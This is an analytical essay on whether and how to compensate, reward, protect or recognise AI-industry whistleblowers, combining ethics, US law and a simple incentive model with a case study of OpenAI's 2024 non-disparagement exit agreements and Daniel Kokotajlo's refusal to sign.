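# Support and recognition for AI safety researchers and whistleblowers who bear personal costs

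## What insiders risk, and why others might owe them support

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. In the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, most insiders are employees of the companies that train large AI models, and they can learn of a safety problem months before a regulator or journalist does. Some of them lose money, jobs or standing because they speak up. Business ethicists have long asked what, if anything, other people owe whistleblowers, but the question is fairly new in AI.

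Three groups of people take personal risks over AI safety. Some employees disclose a danger while they still hold their jobs. Others resign, either to speak freely or because they no longer want to contribute to the work. The third group is researchers who never worked at an AI company but criticise one from a university or non-profit while depending on it for funding, data or access to its models. Ordinary definitions of whistleblowing best fit the first group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists the elements that scholars usually include: insider status, non-public information, illegal or immoral activity, avoidance of the usual chain of command, and an intention to solve the problem. An engineer who resigns over a publicly known danger reveals no non-public information, and an outside researcher lacks insider status. Still, both can suffer for having warned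 people, and most of the arguments for support depend on the warning they gave and what they suffered for it, rather than on whether the company employed them.

In a hypothetical from *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), an engineer finds a severe safety flaw in a model. The research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

### What speaking up costs

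An employee who leaves an AI company immediately loses their salary and any promised equity they do not yet own. Equity, meaning shares or similar rights, makes up a good part of pay at these companies and vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years. If the company's value is climbing fast, the unvested equity can be worth more than several years of salary.

The damage to a career may last longer. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a specialist who is unwelcome at one of them has few other places to go, and companies can blacklist a person without putting anything in writing. Insiders can also face legal costs. Tyler Shultz, who worked at the blood-testing company Theranos, told a state regulator in 2015 that the firm was deceiving people about its products. He was right, but the company's lawyers still hounded him and his family, which cost them hundreds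 of thousands of dollars.

Harm to reputation and health is harder to measure. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that the public tends either to revile whistleblowers as traitors or to praise them as heroes, and that organisations demote, bully and fire them. The political theorist C. Fred Alford wrote that most whistleblowers who get fired lose their homes, a claim quoted in Bouville's *Whistle-Blowing and Morality* (2008). One of Alford's interviewees, whose story Felix (2019) retells, said he had lost his family and his home. People who agree to tell a researcher about a ruined life are probably not typical whistleblowers, so "most" may be an overestimate.

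*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Whistleblowers suffered retaliation in 57–67% of them, and speaking up harmed their career prospects in 43–57%. The low end of each range counts cases that the public record leaves unclear as a no, and the high end counts them as a yes. Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats, including three employees of private companies.

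The sample of thirty is small. A bigger problem, which Beri and Baker point out, is that it includes only famous cases in which the tip eventually succeeded. An engineer whose complaint went nowhere and who quietly left the industry would not appear in it. It isn't clear which way this biases the figures, since fame may attract retaliation, retaliation may make a case famous, or fame may protect people a little. The study is decent evidence that retaliation is common, but it can't be used to estimate the odds for an engineer at an AI company in 2026.

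### The US legal baseline

Many of the largest AI companies are in California, so American employment law is the starting point. Under the default US rule, known as employment at will, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract, a statute or a court-made exception forbids it. (Montana is the only state that departs from this rule for most workers.) A fired whistleblower who wants to challenge the dismissal therefore has to show that an exception applies.

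The exceptions for private companies mostly cover reports of illegal conduct. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by the whistleblower attorneys Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, describes them. General state laws may protect a worker who reports a breach of another state law, such as fraud or theft, and many let the worker recover lost earnings and legal fees. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. Ronickher and Rothberg represent whistleblowers and have an interest in more legislation, but their description of the existing rules is fairly standard.

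As a result, these statutes often don't cover warnings about AI. An employee who reports that her company has faked its accounts has many legal protections. But suppose she reports that the company plans to release its next model even though it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. If no rule forbids the release, she has reported something legal, and most of these statutes don't stop her employer from firing her for it.

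Congress has usually filled such gaps one industry at a time. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, lists the nuclear industry in 1978, the federal government in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. California has protected some reports of catastrophic AI risk since January 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further. Luskin also observes that authorities depend more on insiders when an industry has few rules, because they have little other way to learn what goes on. The illegality requirement is therefore perverse, because it protects fewer reports in industries where the public has more need of insiders to talk.

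Even a perfect law against retaliation would do little for some of the people who bear personal costs, because it covers only what an employer does to a worker. Someone who resigns on principle usually has no dismissal to contest, and an outside critic isn't employed by the company they criticize.

### Four forms of support

Compensation makes up for a loss. If an engineer gives up $500,000 and someone later pays her that amount, the payment restores her finances, though it may not restore her career. The money can come from anyone, including the employer under a court order, a public fund, or a private donor.

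Compensation makes up for a person's loss, while a reward leaves them better off than before. A single payment can include both. If somebody who lost $500,000 receives $700,000, the first $500,000 is compensation and the rest is a reward. The American award programmes don't base payments on the loss. According to Beri and Baker, the two main financial regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, pay a whistleblower 10–30% of the sanction that results from the tip. Whistleblowers can therefore receive millions without having lost anything, but they get nothing if the regulator collects no penalty, even if they lost everything.

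Protection prevents or reverses the loss itself. It includes bans on retaliation, orders to give people their jobs back, and channels for anonymous reporting. Beri and Baker add witness protection for people who receive threats, and S visas (American visas for informants) for whistleblowers from abroad. The visas matter because a foreign engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on her employer risks losing that right along with her salary. *How to design an AI ethics board* suggests that an independent board could act as a trusted contact, report the problem to the company's directors and advise the whistleblower on finding a lawyer. It concedes that this only works if employees know about the board and trust it.

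Recognition is moral credit, meaning praise, trust or honours for an act that people judge to have been right and to have required personal sacrifice. It is easy to give and doesn't cover living expenses, but it can repair some harms that money can't. When an engineer's old colleagues call her a traitor, a public statement from people the field respects, saying that she acted well, directly addresses the damage to her reputation. It might also help with her next job interview.

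A person can have a good claim to credit, financial support or protection from retaliation without having a claim to all three. A rich founder who quits over safety may deserve a lot of credit but need no money. An employee who reports a real danger to spite his manager deserves little credit, but the company still should not fire him for it.

### Desert, fairness and incentives

One reason to support these people is that they deserve it. Philosophical discussions of desert usually start with Joel Feinberg's essay "Justice and Personal Desert" (1963). Feinberg held that a person deserves something because of a fact about that person, typically something they did, and that people can deserve prizes, rewards, praise and reparation on different grounds. An insider who gives up a great deal to warn strangers seems to deserve a response, even if the response does no further good.

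Desert gives a rough sense of how much an insider is owed. A bigger sacrifice, a harder decision and a better motive all merit more. Luck should matter less, so a careful warning that nobody heeded would merit about as much as the same warning given to a receptive boss. But desert doesn't determine a dollar amount or who should pay it. Anyone who knows the facts can give an insider the praise she deserves, and any prize-giver can award a prize she deserves. Desert therefore works best as an argument for recognition, and worst as an argument that a particular person or fund must pay.

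Fairness does better on both counts. If a warning makes millions of people safer and one person bears the whole loss, the millions are free-riding on her. H. L. A. Hart, in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), and later John Rawls argued that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme ought to carry their share of its burdens. On this argument, she should be compensated for her loss and no more, since a larger payment would be unfair to the people funding it. The beneficiaries should pay, and when the danger threatens everyone, that means the public, probably through taxes. Each share would be tiny, since $500,000 spread over 100 million households is half a cent each.

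Robert Nozick's objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) has some force here. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He thought that someone who had enjoyed listening would not owe them a day of their own time, because people cannot put you in their debt by giving you benefits you never asked for. The public likewise never asked the engineer to blow the whistle. A defender can reply that safety differs from entertainment because nearly everybody wants it and nobody can practically be asked in advance. Civil-law countries have a very old doctrine for a similar case, *negotiorum gestio*, under which a person who steps in uninvited to protect an absent neighbour's property can reclaim the expenses but usually cannot charge a fee. The doctrine is roughly the fairness argument in legal form, including the limit on how much is owed.

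An employer that causes the loss by retaliating has done wrong and should pay for it. The public owes a share only if the employer cannot or will not pay. But a resignation may involve no wrong by anyone. In that case, only the beneficiaries could owe support, and anyone who argues that fairness requires it must answer Nozick's objection without appealing to any wrongdoing.

The incentive argument is instead about encouraging future warnings. Economists since Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) have argued for subsidising activities that mainly benefit other people, because otherwise too few people will do them. Warning others of danger is one such activity. On this view, whether or not the insider deserves the payment, its purpose is to influence the next insider, who is watching what happened to this one. It should be just large enough to change her decision. Anyone may pay,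 provided that potential whistleblowers believe in advance that the money will come. A surprise gift ten years later does nothing for incentives unless other people take it as a sign of what they can expect.

The award programmes pay whistleblowers out of the wrongdoer's penalty, which has the advantage that the party that caused the harm funds the incentive. But they have the same gap as the legal baseline. Where no law forbids the danger, there is no penalty to fund an award. Luskin notes that Congress typically creates awards only when it passes overarching standards for an industry, which it had not done for AI when she wrote.

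### A small model of the decision

An insider's interest in speaking can be far from everyone else's. Let c be the insider's loss from speaking, p the chance that the warning works, B the total benefit to society if it does, and b the insider's own share of that benefit. An insider who cares only about herself speaks if pb > c, while society as a whole gains if pB > c.

With the invented values c = $500,000, p = 1%, B = $10 billion and b = $10,000, the insider would spend $500,000 for an expected benefit of $100 (1% of $10,000). Society's expected benefit is $100 million (1% of $10 billion), or 200 times the cost, so she should speak from everyone's point of view except her own. Even if the warning were certain to work, she would still be paying $500,000 for $10,000. For society, the warning is worth having at any chance of success above 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

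The gap that support has to close is $500,000 minus $100, so $499,900. It can come in several forms, again with invented figures.

| Support | When it arrives | Insider's expected position |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | –$499,900 |
| Half the loss repaid | Whether or not the warning works | –$249,900 |
| Legal protection that cuts the loss to $100,000 | Whether or not the warning works | –$99,900 |
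| $499,900 repaid | Whether or not the warning works | $0 |
| Reward of $49.99 million | Only if the warning works | $0 |

Repaying every insider who speaks up costs the payer the same on average as rewarding only those who succeed, because a 1% chance of $49.99 million is also worth $499,900. But with the reward, an insider has a 99% chance of ending up half a million dollars poorer, and most people with a mortgage would refuse that bet even at fair odds. The reward would therefore have to be even larger to persuade them, while a promise to cover their losses would persuade them for less money. But the promise would also pay people whose warnings were rightly rejected.

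Real people are less selfish than this. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their cases, and a financial one in 27%. Suppose the insider gives some weight to benefits that go to strangers. With these numbers a weight of half a cent on the dollar is enough: anyone who cares about other people's gains at least that much will speak without being paid. This helps to explain why anybody speaks at all. It also means that incentive payments make the most difference to people with the weakest moral motives, while the desert argument favours the ones who would have done it for free. (Whether payment spoils a good motive is a further question, and one for evidence more than arithmetic.)

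The harm a whistleblower suffers can also depend on how the organisation responds. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models this for hospital staff in Britain's National Health Service. In this model, reporting always harms the whistleblower, and she is punished further only if the organisation declines the report. If the organisation validates it, she receives a benefit instead of the further punishment. A better chance of a fair hearing therefore helps her in two ways, by making the benefit more likely and the punishment less likely.

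In the same model, her colleagues also have payoffs. Backing her takes time and leaves them exposed. If the organisation validates the report, they share the credit, which grows with the seriousness of what she revealed. If it declines the report, their own reputations suffer. A colleague who thinks she will probably lose therefore has good reason to keep quiet, even though his testimony might have helped her win. This means an insider benefits from an investigator who takes reports seriously, even before she receives any money.

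The model should not be given too much weight, because no one knows p or B for a real warning about AI. This problem is worst when the stakes are highest. If B rises from $10 billion to $10 trillion, a warning with a one-in-a-million chance of working has an expected value of $10 million, well above the $500,000 cost. If B is the survival of humanity, the formula would justify almost any warning from almost anyone, so some other test is needed to tell serious warnings from wild ones.

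### Duty, or more than duty?

If the engineer was only doing her duty, perhaps she deserves no special credit. Philosophers have debated this mostly through the idea of supererogation, which covers acts that are good but go beyond what duty requires. The modern debate began with J. O. Urmson's "Saints and Heroes" (1958). Urmson argued that the traditional division of actions into obligatory, permitted and prohibited has no place for the act of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him. Nobody could have demanded it of him, and it is absurd to call it merely permitted. Urmson concluded that we need another category for acts that deserve praise but that nobody can be blamed for not doing.

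Whistleblowing at great personal sacrifice looks like a candidate for supererogation, which means doing good beyond what duty requires. On Urmson's view, the whistleblower earns full praise and her silent colleagues earn no blame. It is less clear what this view implies about repaying her, because people who give freely aren't normally owed anything in return. But repayment was part of the word's original context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces it to the Latin version of the parable of the Good Samaritan, where it means paying out more than is due. In that passage, the Samaritan leaves an injured man with an innkeeper and promises to repay whatever extra the innkeeper spends.

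Richard De George, whose conditions became the standard account in business ethics, thought that whistleblowing could be a duty, though not often. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out the conditions in full:

1. The organisation will do serious and considerable harm to the public through its product or policy.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
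3. She has exhausted the other internal procedures, or as many as the danger allows.
4. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

In De George's scheme, the first three conditions make whistleblowing permissible, and all five make it required. Many AI warnings would be permissible but not required. Impartial experts disagree about the same evidence on future AI systems, so the fourth condition is hard to meet. The engineer in the model fails the fifth, since 1% is far from "probably" and half a million dollars is arguably not a reasonable cost. She may speak but is not obliged to, so if she does, she goes beyond her duty.

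The fifth condition implies that good support would make speaking up less optional, which supporters of compensation may not welcome. Speaking up is optional partly because of what an insider stands to lose. If her losses are repaid in full and she has a channel that usually works, her silence becomes much harder to excuse. Some people now seen as heroes would then only be doing what they should, and others who stay silent would face blame that they currently escape.

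Michael Davis rejected the focus on preventing harm. He pointed to Roger Boisjoly, the rocket engineer who testified about the *Challenger* space shuttle after it exploded, too late to prevent the disaster. Davis held that the point of whistleblowing is to avoid complicity. An employee must speak when she believes that her firm is doing serious wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. This account applies fairly well to a researcher who trains the models she is afraid of, but less well to people who have left their employer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it covers only current insiders, and so excludes Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden.

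If Davis is right, the whistleblower is ending her own part in the wrongdoing. That earns respect, but her claim to financial support from others seems weaker, because she is doing what she already owed. Resignations from AI companies directly raise the question of how much credit people should get for warning about something they helped build. The problem is not limited to AI, since Beri and Baker judged that between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers they studied had been complicit in the wrongdoing.

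Other writers move the duty from the individual to the organisation. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) distinguish whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience from whistleblowing as an ordinary part of how an organisation holds itself to account. Their book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* argues that individual dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty, and that the real duty belongs to the institutional practice. On that view, reporting a flaw is part of the job, so a special reward for it would be strange, but the organisation has to provide a working channel and make sure that nobody suffers for using it. Jing replies in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that this is too idealistic, because it assumes an organisation that is already transparent and works well. In one that is secretive by design, the duty returns to individuals. Jing's worry is relevant to AI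 companies because they guard their research closely, although Jing's own examples are the KGB and the CIA.

In *Saints and Heroes*, a reply to Urmson under the same title, Pybus denies that supererogatory acts (good acts beyond what duty requires) exist and puts Urmson's cases back into the traditional classification. Engineering ethics can seem equally strict. Professional codes place public safety above loyalty to the employer, and Bouville quotes a textbook by Martin and Schinzinger which holds that whistleblowing is obligatory whenever it is permissible. Bouville replies that the retaliation is so dreadful that morality has to leave people a way out of this obligation.

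Most of the case for supporting insiders holds whether or not they had a duty to act. We often praise people for doing their duty when they had to overcome fear to do it. Duty doesn't rule out compensation either. A firefighter has a duty to enter a burning building, but that is no reason to make her pay her own hospital bill if she is hurt. A duty does weaken the claim that she merits a reward. It doesn't weaken the case for rewarding her to encourage others, since people do not reliably do their duty without an incentive.

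### Objections to supporting people who speak out

A false alarm can damage a company, its customers and innocent colleagues, and generous support will presumably produce more false alarms. We can add this harm to the model as an amount D that every failed warning costs other people. With the earlier numbers, society then gains only if D is below about $100 million. Delaying a major product for a few weeks could well cost more than that, so the objection is serious. However, warnings often fail because nobody listens, and an ignored warning does the company hardly any harm. Support can also depend on the quality of the evidence, along the lines of De George's fourth condition. The test should be what the person could reasonably believe at the time, because paying only those whom events prove right would abandon careful people who turned out to be mistaken.

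Disclosure may also break a promise. Employees agree to keep secrets, and some secrets at an AI company deserve keeping. Leaking details of a security weakness, or the files that make up a model, could create the danger that the whistleblower fears. Delmas (2015), writing about government leaks, treats them as wrong by default but sometimes justified, because leaks such as the Pentagon Papers have exposed serious wrongdoing. The same view seems right for AI. A breach of confidence needs a justification, and it is easier to justify when the employee discloses less and tells fewer people. Supporters can act on this by favouring those who went to a regulator, or who described a danger without handing over the means to cause it. But they cannot reasonably demand that people use official channels that do not exist, or that lead back to the manager who made the threat.

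The last objection concerns loyalty. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* mentions scholars who worry that whistleblowing is disloyal by definition. Many business ethicists think that employees owe their firms some loyalty, but that a great enough harm can outweigh it. Others, such as Ronald Duska, reply that employment is an exchange of money for labour, which creates no loyalty to betray. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* adds that silence can itself breach the duty not to cause harm to others.

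Duska's reply works against the firm, but I doubt it would satisfy the whistleblower's colleagues, who may be her friends and whose own shares will lose value if her warning is heeded. They did not agree to bear that loss. They may lose something real, though a large enough danger to the public outweighs it. But if fairness is the reason for supporting the whistleblower, it is also a reason to support some of them. A colleague who confirms her story runs many of the same risks, usually with less chance of becoming famous for it, and a fund or law that helps only the person named in the press will leave him out.

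## The OpenAI exit agreement of 2024 and the proposal to repay Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him most of what his family owned. Some people in AI safety proposed paying him back. His case is a good test of the argument for compensation because the expected loss could be roughly estimated in dollars, his employer had threatened to impose it, and somebody offered to try to raise the money.

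### How the agreement worked

In 2024 OpenAI paid its staff partly in Profit Participation Units, which work much like shares. Many employees earned more from these units than from their salaries, and they assumed that vested units were theirs for good. But the paperwork they signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days, or the company would cancel their units, including the vested ones. The blogger Zvi reproduces this condition in *OpenAI*.

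A general release is normally a waiver of the right to sue over past events, and even an employee who read the condition carefully might have expected nothing more. OpenAI's release also required departing employees to settle disputes by arbitration and barred them from recruiting colleagues or interfering with the business. It included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that covered criticism based on public information, so a former employee might have broken it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor.

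The release also contained a confidentiality clause that covered the release itself. Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. So outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said only nice things about OpenAI was content or barred from criticizing it, and current employees couldn't learn from former ones what they would have to sign.

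OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. Vox found two cases in which the exit documents expired after seven days, although the original paperwork allowed 60. When employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer, company representatives pushed back and reminded one of them that not signing could affect their equity. One man hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then sent him new documents that barred him from future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are occasional sales at which employees of a private company can sell their equity, and OpenAI's units could not be sold any other way. Without them, he could not have turned his equity into cash, even if it was worth a lot on paper.

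Non-disparagement agreements are fairly common in the technology industry, but companies usually buy them with extra severance pay, and an employee who turns down the severance is no worse off. OpenAI offered leavers only what they had already earned, so anyone who refused could become much poorer. This may also have made the agreement legally weak, since a contract generally requires each side to give something. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, pointed out that if OpenAI would never have cancelled anyone's units, as it later insisted, then the people who signed got nothing in return.

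### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo said he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In a LessWrong thread started by the user simeon_c, he wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company but wasn't sure yet what he would want to say. He still had to protect OpenAI's confidential information, as he had promised when he joined. His refusal meant giving up money to keep the option of criticising OpenAI later, which isn't whistleblowing in the usual sense. Because he hadn't accepted the secrecy clause, he could tell people what he thought the choice had cost him.

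In April 2025 Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how he had decided whether to sign. He and his wife discussed it for a while, consulted friends and got some legal advice. Several of his friends had signed on their last day without reading all of the paperwork. He took seriously the argument that he could sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, since the company would hardly dare to sue him. He was afraid throughout, especially of breaking the law by accident, but later thought he had been more afraid than he needed to be.

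Patel suggested that the threat was an obvious bluff that would collapse once a journalist heard about it. But Kokotajlo had expected only a small news story and some sympathy from AI safety people, so he was not counting on a public outcry to save his money. Patel also said the refusal went beyond what duty required, since Kokotajlo had nothing urgent to say. The same conclusion follows from De George's conditions, under which an employee with no specific harm to report has no duty to go public.

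A person close to OpenAI told a reporter that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who hadn't signed the exit agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left shortly before him, may be an exception. As Kokotajlo understood it, Aschenbrenner had no vested equity because he had worked at OpenAI for less than a year, but the company offered to let him vest some if he signed, and he refused. Because OpenAI was offering new equity rather than threatening to take back vested equity, it was on firmer legal ground and had little reason to back down. Neither Kokotajlo nor Patel was certain what happened to the equity. If Kokotajlo was right, though, Aschenbrenner did lose his, and the fundraising discussion should have been about him instead of Kokotajlo.

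### The reports of May 2024

Piper published her first article on 17 May 2024. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. He repeated that the company had never taken back vested equity, and said that he hadn't known about the provision and that it should never have been in any document. He added that his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month and that worried former employees could contact him.

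Altman may well have been right that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's units. But if practically everybody signed, the company never had a reason to, and the threat had worked perfectly. His claim that he didn't know is harder to accept. On 22 May, Vox published documents that the company's executives had signed:

- Altman signed the incorporation papers of the holding company for OpenAI's equity on 10 April 2023. They contained the 60-day condition. They also let the company reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, and choose who could sell in tender offers.
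- Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed a separation letter telling leavers that they had to sign the release to keep their vested units.
- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement itself.

Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. A signature doesn't prove that Altman read the papers. Zvi grants that no chief executive can read every legal document, but he found the excuse unbelievable here because lawyers rarely put such unusual terms in a contract unasked. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI didn't directly answer.

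On the same day OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, except where the promise was mutual. It then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. (Whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission later that year.)

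The promise did not commit OpenAI to letting critics sell their shares in tender offers. OpenAI said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. There is a little evidence that people have since felt freer to talk. Fortune (2026) reports that a former OpenAI researcher named Ho called the leading AI companies overvalued in July 2026, and advised his old colleagues to sell shares if they could, while he held about $700,000 in locked-up shares. But he was commenting on share prices, which is very different from accusing a company of endangering the public.

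### What Kokotajlo gave up, and whether he got it back

Kokotajlo almost certainly kept his equity. The first reports said he had surrendered it, and he believed so too, but OpenAI's later assurance covered people who hadn't signed the exit agreement. In September 2024, TIME wrote that his decision "would have cost him" about $2 million, which suggests it didn't. He told Patel that things had worked out better than he expected, and contrasted himself with Aschenbrenner, who he thought had actually lost his equity. Some doubt remains because he didn't explicitly say in that interview that he still had his.

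Kokotajlo thought he was giving up equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. Another LessWrong user asked whether the family would have $15 or $100 left for every $85 given up, and he said $15. If the equity was worth $2 million, the family had at most about $2.35 million in all ($2 million divided by 0.85), and losing the equity would have left them with at most about $350,000. Under the other reading, they would have had up to $2.35 million left. If the equity was 90% of their net worth, they would have had about $220,000 left.

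These figures depend on the price of equity he couldn't freely sell, and he wrote that he didn't know how to value it. He also said his family was doing fine, and later that the money made basically no difference to their well-being. He expected AI to transform the world by the end of the decade, which made extra savings less attractive to him. A colleague who has debts or who expects to retire in 2055 would feel the same loss much more.

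Kokotajlo deserves moral credit because he was prepared to lose about $2 million in equity when he made his decision, and getting it back hardly changes that. But if he kept the equity, there was little left to compensate beyond legal costs and several frightening weeks, so a $2 million payment would have been a reward.

### The proposal to repay him

The LessWrong thread began before Piper's article, when Kokotajlo appeared to have lost the money. simeon_c called his refusal a public service and asked whether AI safety funders could give him "some money or social reward". simeon_c wrote that repaying everything might be too much, but that a partial payment would reward what he had done and encourage future safety researchers not to sign. Habryka asked how much Kokotajlo had given up and said he might try to raise "some substantial fraction" of it to create a precedent. Kokotajlo gave his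 85% estimate and told people not to worry about his family.

If the proposal is meant to reward Kokotajlo, it is enough that he deserves the money. It is weaker as an incentive, because the next person to leave could only guess whether donors would repay her too. Suppose she has $2 million at stake and thinks there is a 25% chance that donors will repay half. Her expected repayment is $250,000, so refusing to sign would still cost her $1.75 million on average. A binding promise to repay half would be worth $1 million. A single precedent is therefore worth much less to her than a fund with written rules and money already set aside.

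The fund would also have to exist, and she would have to know about it, before she resigned. Nobody can raise a million dollars within the seven-day deadline, and once she has signed, she can't tell donors what she signed. The fund would be expensive too. Repaying half of $2 million to each of ten leavers would take $10 million, and that amount would rise with the company's share price.

A reliable repayment fund could also lead AI companies to hire fewer people who openly worry about the risks. In an exchange that Zvi quotes, Tristan Wegner raised this concern about Jelle Donders's proposal to guarantee the legal fees of former OpenAI safety staff who broke their agreements. A fund probably wouldn't do much to discourage such hiring at a company that didn't threaten departing employees, because it would never have to pay anyone who left that company.

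### Repayment or a lawsuit

Another commenter in the thread thought donors should pay for legal action against OpenAI instead. The threat to take vested equity seemed unlikely to survive in court, and a ruling against it would protect every former employee, including those who would never hear of a fund. Legal action would also avoid financially rewarding OpenAI for behaving badly.

A numerical example illustrates the commenter's last point. Suppose OpenAI cancels $2 million of a departing employee's units, which makes everyone else's units worth slightly more, and a lawsuit would cost donors $500,000 (an invented figure). The table leaves out OpenAI's own legal costs.

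| What donors do | Leaver | Donors | OpenAI's other owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | –$2 million | $0 | +$2 million |
| Repay the leaver | $0 | –$2 million | +$2 million |
| Fund a lawsuit that wins | $0 | –$500,000 | $0 |
| Fund a lawsuit that loses | –$2 million | –$500,000 | +$2 million |

Repayment compensates the departing employee, but OpenAI's owners keep the $2 million and charitable donors cover the loss. This is a bad result if the employer ought to pay for the harm it causes. However, OpenAI presumably wanted silence more than it wanted the units. An employee who knows that donors will repay her can refuse to sign, so the threat to take her units is less useful for keeping her silent.

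Lawsuits can take years, and a settlement or private arbitration sets no precedent. Many people never enforce their legal rights, because suing is expensive and they might lose. Once OpenAI had announced that it would not cancel any units, a former employee in Kokotajlo's position had no lost equity to sue over.

Once he realised how bad the contracts were, Habryka came to think that legal funding was a slightly better use of money than repayment, though he guessed that both were worth funding. Donors could also combine the two through a fund that repays departing employees immediately, on condition that they hand over whatever they later recover from the company. Insurers do something similar when they pay a customer for damage that somebody else caused. Under that condition, donors who had repaid Kokotajlo in early May would probably have been entitled to their money back by the end of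 the month.

As far as is publicly known, nobody raised any money. One user asked Habryka to tell them if a chance to donate came up, and mentioned another interested person. Habryka said he would try to post one, and the discussion of funding ended there. OpenAI backed down because of the press coverage and, in Kokotajlo's account, because its own employees supported him. This cost much less than either proposal would have, but the next person who refuses to sign can't count on the same outcome. Journalists had a secret lifelong gag order to write about, and a more ordinary contract would not have caused such an uproar.

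### Would the money have done more good?

One commenter asked whether the sacrifice was worth it if Kokotajlo would otherwise have used the money altruistically. The question is fair to ask of someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI, because $2 million would pay for ten years of a safety researcher's work at $200,000 a year.

In hindsight the refusal looks like the better choice. It helped expose the agreement, and OpenAI soon released most former employees from it. Kokotajlo later signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI, and he probably kept the money as well. But other former employees also took risks by giving documents to Vox, so he doesn't deserve all the credit, and he couldn't have foreseen the result. If he had given OpenAI's retreat a 5% chance, it would have had to be worth $40 million to match a $2 million donation, leaving aside the value of his own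 freedom to speak. That figure is not absurd, since OpenAI was then valued at about $80 billion and its former staff know more than almost anyone about its risks, but nobody knows how to check it.

The same commenter pointed out that a reward scheme might be worthwhile even if Kokotajlo's refusal wasn't, because someone with a more important criticism might be less willing than he was to pay for the right to make it.

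### Secret agreements and safety jobs

Habryka would have been very surprised if the refusal had not been worth it, but he gave a different reason. He thought signing a non-disclosure agreement with a major AI developer, and especially a non-disparagement agreement, should probably disqualify a person from leadership positions in AI safety. Kokotajlo had a decent chance of getting one, and few people could do those jobs well.

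Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, strongly disagreed about NDAs. He had signed at least three with OpenAI: when he worked there for a month, when he attended an event, and when he gave a talk at the office. An ordinary NDA protects particular information and leaves the signer free to discuss what they learn elsewhere. He thought non-disparagement agreements were much worse, and that people who had signed secret ones should at least not hold roles in which others might take their silence about a company as approval.

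Habryka then accepted that NDAs about specific data were fine. He still objected to very broad ones, and to any that forbid signers from revealing that the agreement exists. He had met many people who found the legal boundaries so unclear that they said almost nothing about their old employer, even without a non-disparagement clause.

Shlegeris's rule is better because it depends on the job. A secret promise not to criticise OpenAI matters a great deal if someone advises a government on whether OpenAI's models are safe, and very little if she studies the mathematics of small neural networks. Habryka's original rule would also punish people twice, since many of them signed under a short deadline and a threat to their savings. Unlike a repayment fund, it would discourage signing without costing donors anything, but it would burden the employee rather than the company that wrote the contract.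 Either rule should also take into account what a person must still keep quiet about, since it would make little sense to exclude someone for a promise that OpenAI has since released her from.

To make such rules workable, Habryka suggested that people publicly list their NDAs and roughly what each one covers, for example on their LessWrong profiles. One user did so straight away. Another replied that it is useless for others to know about most NDAs, that the most important duties of secrecy are often unwritten, and that people should flag only unusual agreements, such as promises not to share opinions about an organisation.

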